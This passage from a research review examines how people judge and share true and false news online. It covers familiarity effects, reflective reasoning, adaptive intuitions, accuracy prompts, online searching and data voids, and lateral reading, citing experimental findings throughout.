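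These effects are small compared with the 24-point gap, on a 100-point scale, between the average ratings of true and false news in Pfänder and Altay's study. Still, a few points could change a yes-or-no judgement about a borderline story, and ratings rose more for false headlines than for true ones. Orchinik and colleagues warn that repetition in a laboratory may differ in important ways from repetition elsewhere.

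Repeated statements are better evidence when they are independent, as when three reporters separately confirm an event. If a reader sees the same post three times because three friends shared it, the second and third viewings add very little evidence, but the story may still feel more familiar.

Familiarity matters more for some people and in some settings. *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* (Lyons, 2023) found that the effect of earlier exposure increased with age and was strongest among people aged 60 and over, especially for false news. Sultan and colleagues found that older adults were better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. The two findings are compatible because older readers may judge new stories well and still be more easily swayed by stories they have seen before.

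*An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports two preregistered experiments in which earlier exposure to headlines had less effect on participants who had considered whether the headlines were true when they first saw them. Judging how interesting the headlines were did not reduce the effect. A person scrolling for entertainment is closer to the participants who judged interest.

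### Whether readers start from trust or doubt

Psychologists disagree about what people do with a claim before they have any particular reason to trust or reject it. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, author of *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that people are hard to fool. He thinks they compare what they are told with what they already believe, look for reasons to trust the speaker, and tend to keep their existing view unless one of these gives them a reason to change it. In Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*, he also says that committed political supporters consume 80% to 90% of online misinformation and had made up their minds before seeing it.

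According to truth-default theory, people believe what others tell them without considering whether it is false, unless something makes them suspicious. An obvious motive to deceive, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from someone else can do this. The communication researcher Timothy Levine developed the theory largely to explain why people are so poor at detecting lies. He regards the default as useful because most communication is honest, and people who questioned everything would find it hard to learn or cooperate.

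The two accounts make the same predictions about many posts. Both predict that readers will reject the Iceland story if it strikes them as absurd, and accept an ordinary story from an outlet they trust. They differ most when the reader knows little about a claim and does not recognise its source. Truth-default theory predicts that the reader will accept the claim, while Mercier's account predicts that they will give it little weight.

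The average participant in headline experiments is slightly too doubtful. This seems to support Mercier, but it is poor evidence of how people react when nobody asks them whether a headline is accurate. The question itself suggests that the headline might be inaccurate, which is a trigger for doubt in truth-default theory. In the three papers that used other kinds of headlines, participants leaned towards belief, which fits truth-default theory better.

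Mercier's point about committed supporters is a good reason not to assume that everyone who sees a false story changes their mind, but it is a weaker defence of intuition as a filter. Supporters who accept a false story because it fits what they already believe have barely changed their minds, yet they have still failed to identify it as false and may pass it on.

### What changes when people think again

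Researchers who hold the classical view of reasoning expect that thinking longer helps people correct mistaken intuitions. Others, including the legal scholar Dan Kahan, argue that people often use reasoning to defend the beliefs of their political group. If so, more thought would make people more partisan, and clever readers would be better at justifying falsehoods that suit their group.

Pennycook and Rand tested these ideas with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In one earlier study, 65% of people answered 10 cents. People who do well on the test tend to question their first answer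 before giving it.

In the first of two studies, 802 Americans rated 15 true and 15 false headlines and solved seven problems that test reflective thinking. People with higher scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones, with a correlation of 0.27. The correlation was 0.24 when Pennycook and Rand left out headlines that participants had already seen, so greater familiarity with the news does not explain the result. A correlation of 0.27 means that test scores account for about 7% of the variation in discernment, so many people judged better or worse than their scores would suggest.

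Kahan's account predicts that reflective people are more inclined to believe false stories that suit their side. Pennycook and Rand found no sign of this. Among people who preferred Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump, those with higher reflection scores gave lower ratings to false stories that favoured Democrats (a correlation of −0.25). Among those who preferred Trump, the correlation for false stories that favoured Republicans was only −0.08, too weak to rule out chance. The more reflective Trump supporters did better on Republican stories mainly because they gave higher ratings to the true ones.

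Across both studies, with 3,446 participants in total, people who scored higher on the test tended to rate implausible headlines lower and plausible ones higher. This suggests that reflective people make more use of the plausibility check, for stories on either side. But people who do well on the test may differ from others in many ways, so these correlations do not show that thinking longer improves judgement.

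Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, compared first and second answers from the same people. Participants said whether each of 16 political headlines was accurate. They had seven seconds to give their first answer, about the average time people took to read a headline. While answering, they also had to remember a pattern of five dots on a grid, which was meant to leave them little capacity for reasoning. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked. A separate group answered only once, with no time limit or memory task. The two groups included 1,012 people, and another 623 took part in an earlier version with non-political headlines.

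People accepted fewer false headlines in their second answers, but about as many true ones. Bago and colleagues' coefficients imply that reconsidering cut the odds of accepting a false headline by about a third. For example, a person who at first accepted 40% of false headlines would accept about 31% after thinking again.

Participants' first answers were already fairly good. For headlines that suited their politics, the odds of accepting a true headline were about 4.8 times the odds of accepting a false one on the first answer, and about 6.8 times on the second. On the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, about four-fifths of the final difference between true and false headlines was present in the first answer. This is among the best evidence for the smell test, because it shows that much of people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones does not depend on careful thought.

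In their quick first answers, people under pressure accepted more false headlines, whatever their politics, than the group that answered once under no pressure. They also rejected more true headlines that went against their politics. On a fast feed, readers may therefore reject an accurate story they dislike both because of political bias and because they have too little time.

Other researchers have also found that a time limit makes people's judgement worse without making them more gullible in general (*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*). In the same study, familiarity had by far the strongest effect on response bias, although this effect was slightly weaker under time pressure.

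In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) tested 110 people on their own smartphones for two weeks. Participants received fresh headlines from major news outlets during the day, and a language model had altered some of these to contain misinformation. On a five-point scale, participants rated true headlines 3.61 on average and false ones 2.63, a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations. This is somewhat below Pfänder and Altay's average of 1.12. A time limit reduced the estimated gap between true and false headlines by a quarter, from 1.09 to 0.82 points, but had no detectable effect on ratings overall.

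Supporters of the motivated-reasoning account can cite *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, which reports that participants rated headlines that suited their politics as more accurate, and that this bias was larger among people who scored higher on cognitive reflection. The much larger analysis by Sultan and colleagues also supports this account.

In their review, Pennycook and Rand answer that people can judge news along partisan lines without having a partisan motive. Fox News and MSNBC viewers learn different things about the world, so they would find different stories plausible even if they cared only about the truth. It can also be rational to doubt a source that contradicts what one has good reason to believe. More reflective people may simply give more weight to what they think they know. But Pennycook and Rand accept that motivated reasoning could have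 produced some of those beliefs.

Bago and colleagues offer more direct evidence, because they changed how much people could deliberate. They found no sign that people's answers were more partisan after reconsidering, but their estimate is not very precise. The gap between acceptance of agreeable and disagreeable false headlines was 0.21 on the logarithmic scale, and the 95% confidence interval for the change after reconsidering ran from −0.16 to 0.17. The result is therefore consistent with deliberation removing most of that gap or nearly doubling it. The evidence that reconsidering helps people reject false headlines is much stronger than the evidence that it leaves partisan bias unchanged.

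A second look helps people who already know something that counts against the story but did not think of it at first. It provides no new facts, so a reader who knows nothing about Iceland's finances will not learn about them by rereading the headline.

### Intuition as a learned expectation

Brashier and Marsh suggest that people rely on a general expectation about how often information is true, which could settle part of the dispute between Mercier and Levine. If people learn this expectation from experience, they have no fixed tendency to trust or doubt. They will be trusting if most of what appears in their feed is true and suspicious if most of it is false.

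Orchinik, Martel, Rand and Bhui tested this idea in *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, with a large preregistered survey experiment and a replication that gave participants an incentive. Participants judged headlines in a feed that was either mostly true or mostly false. In both feeds they made more errors on the rarer kind of headline than on the common kind, and made those errors faster. People who saw mostly true headlines were more likely to accept a false one, and people who saw mostly false headlines were more likely to reject a true one.

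The speed of the errors helps to show where they come from. Psychologists often model a quick choice as a gradual build-up of evidence towards one of two answers. If a reader expects most headlines to be true, the process starts closer to "true" and needs less evidence to get there. When such a reader accepts a false headline, they do so quickly, before the evidence against it has had much effect. Mistakes in careful reasoning would not normally produce this pattern. Orchinik and colleagues fitted a computational model to the deliberation process and concluded that intuitive responses behave like Bayesian priors, or beliefs the reader holds before seeing a headline about how likely it is to be true.

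Bayes' rule shows how large the effect of a prior can be. The rule says that the odds that a headline is true equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence from the headline itself. Using the measures introduced earlier, the threshold that gives a reader the fewest errors is:

c = −ln(share of items that are true / share that are false) / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a negative c means leaning towards calling items true. Take a reader with a d′ of 1.05, the same ability as Reader A in the first section. If the reader knows the base rate (the share of items that are false) and treats both kinds of error as equally bad, the formula gives these results:

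| Base rate | False items accepted | True items rejected | All items misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 70% | 22% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 70% | 6% | 22% |
| 10% | 94% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 5% | 99% | under 0.1% | 5% |

The reader is equally able to tell true from false in every row. But when one item in 20 is false, the reader makes the fewest errors by accepting nearly everything, including 99% of the falsehoods. These figures are calculated for an ideal reader, and real people may adjust less. Someone who minds believing a falsehood more than missing a true story would also choose a stricter threshold. Still, the calculation shows how intuition can be right about most posts and yet be a poor filter for the rare false ones.

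Orchinik's (2024) thesis, *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, which is based on the same kind of experiment, also reports that intuitions learned in one feed carried over to new environments. Orchinik connects this with the observation that most of the news Americans consume is true. People would then trust a less reliable feed out of a habit that had served them well elsewhere.

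Researchers have found similar carry-over outside news. In *When one graph judgment leads to another*, participants judged whether graphs showed that a treatment had worked. The experimenters varied the proportion of early graphs that showed an effect, then gave everyone a set in which half did. The early proportion still strongly influenced participants' response bias on the later graphs.

Even platforms' warning labels can produce the same kind of habit. In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) put deliberately misplaced warning labels on news headlines in three experiments with 1,313 people. Participants relied on the labels anyway. Horne and Nevo attribute this to people's past experience with labels that were mostly correct.

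If expectations adapt in this way, the usual headline experiment overstates how well people reject falsehoods. Typically half of its headlines are false, so participants have reason to become more suspicious as they go along, and this may explain some of the excess doubt that Pfänder and Altay measured. The same people would probably believe more false stories on a feed where nearly everything else was true. If a platform's feed became less accurate, its users would need time, and some way of finding out which stories had been false, to adjust their intuitions.

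## What users do while scrolling and sharing

Nobody asks social media users to judge whether the stories in their feed are accurate, so they may not use the skill they show in headline experiments. They decide what to read, like or share for many reasons besides accuracy, such as wanting to support a cause or expecting their friends to enjoy a post.

### The gap between belief and sharing

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, compared judgements of accuracy with willingness to share. They recruited 1,015 Americans who used Facebook or Twitter and said they would consider sharing political content. Each participant saw 36 real stories from social media, half of them true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. A random draw decided whether a participant said if each headline was accurate or if they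 would consider sharing it. The table shows how much the share of yes answers differed, in percentage points:

| Difference in yes answers | Asked about accuracy | Asked about sharing |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines minus false ones | 55.9 | 5.9 |
| Own side's headlines minus the other side's | 10.1 | 19.3 |

Whether a headline was true affected people's accuracy ratings more than nine times as much as their willingness to share it. Politics affected sharing more than truth did. One false headline claimed that more than 500 members of a migrant caravan had been arrested with suicide vests. Only 15.7% of Republicans rated it accurate, but 51.1% said they would consider sharing it.

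When people say yes less often, the difference in yes answers between true and false headlines can shrink even if sensitivity stays the same. PsyPost's *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility, study suggests* describes four experiments in which participants read 60 headlines and either judged their truth or said whether they would share them. In all four, sensitivity was higher when people judged truth than when they decided whether to share.

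Thinking about whether to share a headline seems to make people worse at judging whether it is true. Epstein and colleagues (2023) showed true and false headlines about politics and COVID-19 to 3,157 American users of Twitter or Facebook. Some were asked only whether the headlines were accurate, some only whether they would share them, and others both questions, in one order or the other. According to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*, participants were 35% worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the sharing question came first. They were 18% worse when it came second, perhaps because it still distracted them from the next headline. If the 35% refers to the gap between acceptance rates for true and false headlines, someone who normally accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones would accept about 63% and 37% when asked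 about sharing first.

David Rand, one of the researchers, attributed the effect to general distraction. He told MIT News that the team had evidence against another explanation, that people call a story true merely to be consistent with having said they would share it.

People also share less than they say they would. In *Who shares fake news on social media?*, a study in sub-Saharan Africa, respondents read a false article about vaccines and infertility. About 52.1% said they would share it on Facebook, but only 13.8% did when given the chance immediately afterwards. Experiments on intentions can show what makes people more or less willing to share, but they are a poor guide to how many false posts people actually share.

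### False posts in people's own feeds

Geeng, Yee and Roesner (2020), in *Fake News on Facebook and Twitter*, observed how people responded to false posts in their own feeds. They recruited 25 regular social media users and told them only that the study was about how people interact with different types of posts. A browser extension then replaced the content of random posts in each person's feed with stories that Snopes had debunked, so a false story could appear to come from a friend, a group, an advertiser or someone the participant followed. Participants scrolled for around 15 minutes and described their reactions aloud. Three could not do this part because of technical problems, which left 22.

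Participants scrolled past many of the false posts without fully reading them. One stopped reading a post about hurricanes at the word "Florida" because she did not live there. Another skipped a false tweet about vaccination and did not remember it when the researchers showed it to her afterwards. Skipping a post keeps a user from sharing it, but these users had not recognized the posts as false, and they skipped true posts for the same reasons.

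When participants did pay attention, they often took a post at face value, usually because they agreed with its politics or trusted the person who seemed to have posted it. One woman who retweeted a false report that New Zealand's government had taken Fox News off the air also told the researchers that she did not fall for things without source documentation. Another participant liked a post without reading it, to support the LGBTQ group that seemed to have published it.

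Others were more suspicious. One man thought a picture of a storm over Sydney looked edited. He also doubted a caption about Bernie Sanders, clicked through to the article and found that the caption was wrong. Some noticed that a post was unlike anything the group or person usually shared. Knowing what others usually share may make people better judges on their own feeds, and a headline test cannot measure that knowledge. But the extension put stories under the names of people who had not shared them, and a false story that a friend really shared would probably look less out of place.

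Nobody ran a web search during the session, although several participants said they did so at other times. Nobody used the Facebook button that gives information about a source either. Participants said they were tired of politics, not in the mood for news, or unwilling to spend the time. One estimated that he spent less than eight seconds on a confusing tweet before moving on.

The sample is far too small to show how common any of this is. One of the 22 people who scrolled retweeted a false post, which in a random sample would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 23% for the true rate. This sample was not random. About a third were students at one university, and none leaned to the political right. They used a laptop with a researcher beside them, which may have made them more careful than usual, and they could not see comments that might have warned them about a false post.

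### Why people share false stories

Some people share a false story because they believe it. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the rest, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Why people share the story | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | They want to share accurate news but do not think about accuracy | A reminder reduces sharing of stories that people would recognise as false |
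| Habit | Familiar cues on the site trigger sharing automatically | Frequent sharers pass on true and false stories, from both political sides, with less selection |
| Partisan or social motives | They want to help their side, win approval or entertain | A reminder changes little, while other people's reactions matter more |
| Distrust | They reject official accounts | People with the least trust in institutions share the most |

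According to the inattention account, proposed by Pennycook and colleagues, people may value accuracy more than anything else about a story, but it doesn't affect what they share if they aren't thinking about it. In an experiment with 710 Americans, they estimated how much false sharing this explains. One group said which headlines they would share, while another rated the accuracy of each headline immediately before deciding. Rating accuracy first stopped people from sharing about 51 of every 100 false headlines they would otherwise have shared. They still shared the other 49, of which they had rated 33 accurate and 16 inaccurate.

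Pennycook and colleagues attribute these three portions to inattention, mistaken belief and a preference for sharing the story anyway. The portion attributed to inattention may be too large, because someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it. Participants also had no followers to please, so the experiment probably understates social motives.

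Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue that likes and comments train people to share. They measured habit with questions such as how much people shared news on Facebook without thinking. In one study, 839 participants decided whether to share eight true and eight false headlines. People with strong habits shared an estimated 42% of the true headlines and 26% of the false ones, compared with 13% and 3% for people with weak habits. The 15% of participants with the strongest habits made 30% to 39% of the shares of false headlines, depending on how the researchers measured habit.

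In another study, people with strong habits were willing to share 16% of the stories that went against their own politics, compared with 3% for people with weak habits. Partisan loyalty would not explain that difference. It is less clear that habit makes people worse at choosing what to share, because the result depends on the measure. In the study of true and false headlines, the gap between the sharing rates for true and false headlines was larger for people with strong habits, at 16 points against 10. But their d′, which adjusts for how often people share anything, was lower, at 0.44 against 0.75.

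The study's figures are also in doubt. Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, a 2025 re-examination, found that the habit score used to represent "weak" habits was below the lowest score a participant could get, so the percentages for that group come from extending a statistical model beyond the data. One of the four habit questions was about reading news rather than sharing it. Transparent Replications judged the evidence inadequate for the study's claims, while Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious the problems are.

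Researchers dispute whether thinking about accuracy deters habitual sharers. Across all participants, people shared 9% of false headlines when they rated accuracy first, compared with 13% when they did not. Ceylan and colleagues found no significant difference in this reduction between people with stronger and weaker habits, but the result would be the same if the exercise helped everyone equally. Transparent Replications (2025) replied that the study probably had too little statistical power to find such a difference, and that it needed more headlines, not more participants.

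People also share claims they doubt. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites research in which people knowingly spread falsehoods because they expected social rewards or found the falsehoods interesting or entertaining. In *No one is immune to misinformation*, a survey of subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, 24% were willing to share possible misinformation. When asked why they shared claims they were unsure of, about 38% said they wanted a second opinion and 37% said the claim seemed interesting. Asking friends for a second opinion is a reasonable way to check a claim, but it also shows the claim to more people.

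If social motives matter, other people's disapproval should discourage sharing. *The Misleading count* tested this in three experiments by displaying a count of "Misleading" marks beside a post's likes. The count reduced people's stated willingness to share misinformation by 0.20 standard deviations. In the British experiment, a high count also reduced it more than a reminder about accuracy did. But readers can also infer from the count that others think the post is false, so the result does not isolate the effect of social motives.

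The evidence that distrust of institutions leads people to share misinformation is weaker. In the African study, people with more trust in institutions were more willing to share the false article and less likely to recognise it as misinformation. But the study used only one article, and trust may have a different effect when a story accuses the authorities of lying.

These explanations can apply to different people, or to the same person at different times. Inattention has the most direct experimental support, because researchers can change what people attend to and see whether their choices change.

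### Accuracy prompts in survey experiments

An accuracy prompt is a short reminder to consider whether content is true. In two experiments with 727 and 780 Americans, Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants to rate the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly to test it for another study. Everyone then said how likely they were to share 24 political headlines. Participants who had received the prompt were less willing than the others to share false headlines, but about as willing to share true ones. The prompt made the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines 2.0 times as large in one experiment and 2.4 times as large in the other. In a third experiment, with 1,268 people, rating how funny a headline was had no detectable effect, so simply rating a headline first does not explain the result.

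In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts to consider accuracy reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10%. For the same experiments, *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reports a 72% increase in sharing discernment, the difference between willingness to share true and false news. That percentage is large because the starting difference is small. If people would share 40% of true headlines and 35% of false ones, reducing the second figure by a tenth would bring it to 31.5%. The difference would rise from 5 points to 8.5, a 70% increase, although people would still share nine-tenths of the false headlines they would have shared before.

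An independent replication found a weaker effect. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, an experiment from March 2020, 856 people decided whether to share headlines about the pandemic, and some of them first rated one unrelated headline. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* repeated this with 701 people and found no significant effect. After adding another 882 people, the researchers found a small effect, with a p-value of 0.017 before correcting for testing twice. Ceylan and colleagues calculated that the prompt made sharing discernment 2.8 times as large in the original experiment and 1.4 times as large in the replication.

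Researchers have also disagreed about whether prompts work on conservatives. Two teams with opposing views jointly analysed 21 surveys of more than 27,000 people and concluded that prompts improve what people on both political sides share (Fleischman, 2024, *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*). In the 20 pooled experiments, the effect was weaker among Republicans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, but not reliably weaker among Republicans in more representative samples.

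Prompts are least effective against plausible falsehoods. In the three experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, the prompt reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had rated least accurate, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71. A prompt, like a second look, adds no information, so a false story that seemed plausible at first will usually still seem plausible after a reminder.

A prompt can instead tell people what to look for. *Good news or bad news?* tested a prompt warning high-school students that positive content was more likely to be misinformation. The students became less willing to share misinformation, but also slightly less willing to share true items. A warning about one feature of false stories will also make people warier of accurate stories that have it.

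### Accuracy prompts on Facebook and Twitter

Pennycook and colleagues also messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. Each private message asked about the accuracy of one non-political headline. The researchers randomly assigned the date each user received the message, then compared users who had received it with those who had not yet. They could not check every article, so they scored each shared link from 0 to 1 using fact-checkers' rating of the whole website.

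Before the message, the average quality score was 0.34. In the 24 hours after it, the score rose by an estimated 4.8% on days when users would have tweeted, or 2.1% across all days. The improvement came from retweets without comment, which made up 72.4% of posts, not from posts that users wrote or commented on. This fits the inattention account, since retweeting without comment takes less thought, but it would also fit a habit that the message briefly interrupted.

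Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, report much larger trials, which used advertisements as prompts. Meta's researchers ran the first in early 2023 with 33 million American Facebook users. Over three weeks, the treatment group saw an average of 3.2 prompts in place of ordinary advertisements. Fact-checkers, a panel of users and Meta's own software identified the misinformation. An academic team ran the second trial on Twitter in 2021 and 2022, showing people about three prompts a day for at least eight days. The results depended heavily on who saw the prompts and how long the researchers measured:

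| Users and period | Change in sharing misinformation or low-quality content |
|---|---|
| Facebook, had shared misinformation in the past week, first hour | 2.6% fewer people shared any |
| Facebook, had not, first hour | No detectable change |
| Facebook, all users, over three weeks | No detectable change |
| Twitter, had recently shared low-quality content, during the campaign | 3.7% less |
| Twitter, the same group, if they saw at least one prompt | 6.3% less (estimate) |
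| Twitter, had not recently shared it, during the campaign | No detectable change |

Lin and colleagues' estimates imply that about 219 of every 10,000 recent sharers on Facebook would normally share misinformation in the hour after an advertisement, compared with about 213 after a prompt. Effects are larger in survey experiments. Lin and colleagues report that in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, which involved 34,286 people, a prompt reduced sharing of false claims by 9.4%. Survey participants can hardly avoid a prompt, whereas only about 60% of the Twitter users assigned to see the advertisements saw one. Classifying posts by website or software is also imprecise, which can make an effect look smaller than it is.

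The amount of other content people shared did not change significantly in either trial, so the prompts did not simply reduce all sharing. On Twitter, however, the proportion of low-quality tweets also did not change significantly, which makes it less certain that users became more selective.

Estimates of how long a prompt's effect lasts depend on how researchers measure it. In the 20 pooled experiments, the effect did not fade significantly from one headline to the next, but each experiment was a short survey. On Facebook, Lin and colleagues found an effect within the hour but none over three weeks, and they think a single prompt probably does little after the browsing session ends. On Twitter, the effect did not fade during the campaign, when users kept seeing new prompts from a set of 50 videos. People therefore seem to need frequent reminders, but the Twitter trial did not establish whether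 sharing stayed lower after the reminders stopped.

In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, Hause Lin, one of the researchers behind the trials, suggests that other kinds of prompts could have a much larger effect if they reached more people for longer. Pop-ups, for example, are harder to ignore than advertisements. But such campaigns do not always change behaviour. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reported null results from two Twitter campaigns aimed at 967,640 users. Those campaigns used a video about emotional manipulation instead of a reminder about accuracy.

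## Whether online searching or training improves judgement

Searching online can give readers new facts about a story, which a reminder to consider accuracy does not. Social media companies, civil society groups and government agencies have all urged people to look up stories they doubt. Someone who does so no longer relies on intuition alone. Training instead tries to improve people's intuition by teaching them, before they see a false story, what to look for.

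### Searching for a fresh false story

Aslett and colleagues predicted that searching online would make people more likely to believe false news, and all five of their experiments supported this. In the first, 3,006 Americans each judged three popular articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search before answering. People in that group called false or misleading articles true 5.7 percentage points more often than the others did, an increase of about 19%.

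In the next three experiments, participants judged an article, then searched and judged it again. One of these experiments reused the same articles months later, when fact-checkers and reliable outlets had had time to respond, and another covered only COVID-19. In the last experiment, participants in the search group had to use Google, and a browser extension recorded their searches. The table shows how much searching changed the share of articles that people called true, in percentage points:

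| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| Fresh articles, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| The same articles months later, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| COVID-19 articles, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| Fresh articles, separate groups, recorded searches | +10.7 | +15.0 |

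In the second experiment, 17.6% of participants who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false or misleading. Reconsidering alone is unlikely to explain this, since Bago, Rand and Pennycook found that people who reconsider headlines without searching accept fewer false ones.

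Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. The gap between acceptance of true and false articles, a rough measure of discernment, grew by 1.5 and 4.3 points in the two experiments that compared separate groups. It shrank by 1.9 to 5.0 points in the three where people answered twice. These changes could easily be due to chance, except perhaps the 5.0-point fall. The experiments therefore show that searching made people more trusting of the articles they looked up, but they don't clearly show that it made people worse at telling true from false.

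Belief in true news rose mostly for articles from low-quality outlets, by between 8 and 23 points. For true articles from mainstream outlets, the change ranged from −2 to +9 points. Aslett and colleagues suggest that finding similar coverage elsewhere reassures readers who do not know an outlet. Finding several copies of a false story may reassure readers in the same way.

The result for false news is weaker for articles on which the fact-checkers agreed more. When Aslett and colleagues kept only articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, searching still increased belief, but the increase was no longer significant in two of the four experiments they checked. The researchers also chose which stories people looked up, whereas users normally choose for themselves. Among participants who weren't encouraged to search, those who did were also more likely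 to believe the false articles, but people who decide to search may differ from others in many ways. The experiments ended in late 2021, and search results may be better or worse now.

### What the searchers found

Aslett and colleagues attribute the effect to data voids, which are topics or search terms with few reliable search results. Careful newspapers have nothing to report about an invented event, while low-quality sites often copy each other's stories and use distinctive phrases that other outlets avoid. Fact-checkers may take days or weeks to publish a ruling, and they never examine most false stories. Someone who searches early may therefore find several pages that repeat the claim and none that dispute it.

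The browser extension recorded the top ten results of each search. Aslett and colleagues counted a site as unreliable if it scored below 60 with NewsGuard, a service whose journalists rate news websites. Of the people who searched about a false or misleading article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

People whose search results contained at least 10% unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article than people who had not searched. Those who saw only very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe it, so good results apparently kept searching from misleading people without helping them recognise that the article was false. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the results depended on what people typed, and people who type different things may also differ in how readily they believe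 a story.

About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable link, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the difference is because these searches tend to find the original article, but when Aslett and colleagues excluded that article, the figures were still 57% and 18%. People with less digital literacy were more likely to search this way.

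One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable result, while none of the searches for "famine" without that word did. Copying the article's wording often led people to pages that shared its view.

*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same search records more closely and found that how people searched was related to whether they got the answer right. The analysis covered 765 queries about misleading articles, from sessions that ended in a clear verdict. People who correctly rejected the article entered 1.82 queries on average, compared with 1.53 for those who believed it. Those who rejected it also used fewer words from the headline and saw results from better-rated sites. But cause and effect could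 run the other way, since a person who already doubts a story has more reason to rephrase the query and keep looking.

Elsweiler and colleagues then tested whether search tips would help. They gave 200 Americans one of four misleading articles and a search page, which showed most participants one of four tips. The tips did not significantly improve the quality of the results people found. Among people who saw no tip, 60% identified the article as false, compared with 78% of those advised to read all the search results before writing a query and between 51% and 57% of those given the other tips. With only about 40 people in each group, even the largest difference could be due to chance. Every article was misleading, so the experiment could not test whether the tips also made people doubt accurate articles.

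Other researchers have found both helpful and harmful effects of searching. In *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), 183 young people judged six news items before and after a search. Correct answers rose by 69% for true items and fell by 16% for false ones, which is consistent with Aslett and colleagues' findings. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, however, reports that 104 people found misinforming videos less credible after searching. Their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The participants had doubted the videos from the start, so they may have searched for reasons to reject them. They might also have become warier of accurate videos, which the rating does not cover.

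### Checking the source instead of the claim

Professional fact-checkers often use a method called lateral reading, in which they leave an unfamiliar page almost at once to look up what others say about its publisher. This may avoid some data voids, because even when a new story has no independent coverage, the website behind it has often existed long enough for others to have described it.

Students can learn lateral reading. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 students whose civics course included the method with 94 who took the ordinary course. Those who had learned it were better at judging whether information was trustworthy. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports a similar result from a trial across an urban school district, in which researchers randomly assigned whole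 classrooms to the lessons or to normal teaching.

These students had a teacher and time to practise, and they knew they were supposed to investigate. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* tested a lighter version on the general public, using a pop-up in a social media setting. Lateral reading helped people judge accuracy, especially when the post gave little information about its source. Looking over the search results before opening one, which resembles the most promising tip that Elsweiler and colleagues tried, also helped. But participants could ignore the pop-up, so its effect is weaker evidence about the technique itself. Paying people for correct answers improved their judgement too, even of technical scientific claims, which suggests that some people can check claims but don't have enough reason to.

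*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a nationally representative trial in Germany that compared the two kinds of search. The 2,666 adults in the trial learned to look up the outlet, learned to look up the claim, or were in a control group. Both methods improved discernment slightly, though not all of the improvements were statistically distinguishable from zero. On average, looking up outlets reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while looking up claims increased trust in trustworthy ones. The researchers found no sign that either method backfired.

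Two weeks later, discernment had improved in every group, including the control group, and differences between the groups were no longer detectable. The lessons therefore gave people at most a brief advantage over those who had simply taken part in the study.

The German result suggests that people who receive some instruction in how to search can avoid the harm Aslett and colleagues found. However, lateral reading helps people judge a post's source, which does not settle whether the post is true. A low-quality outlet sometimes publishes an accurate story, and a reader who judges only by reputation will reject it. The method also helps only when someone has written something reliable about the source. On a social network, the source may be a private account that nobody has described.

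### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot could write good search queries for users. Elsweiler and colleagues simulated this by having Llama 3, a language model, write queries for the 17 false articles from the last experiment by Aslett and colleagues. The model's queries shared few words with the headlines, and the search results came from sites with an average NewsGuard score of about 94 to 95. When people searched in the original experiment, the average was 87 for those who rejected the false article and 83 for those who believed it.

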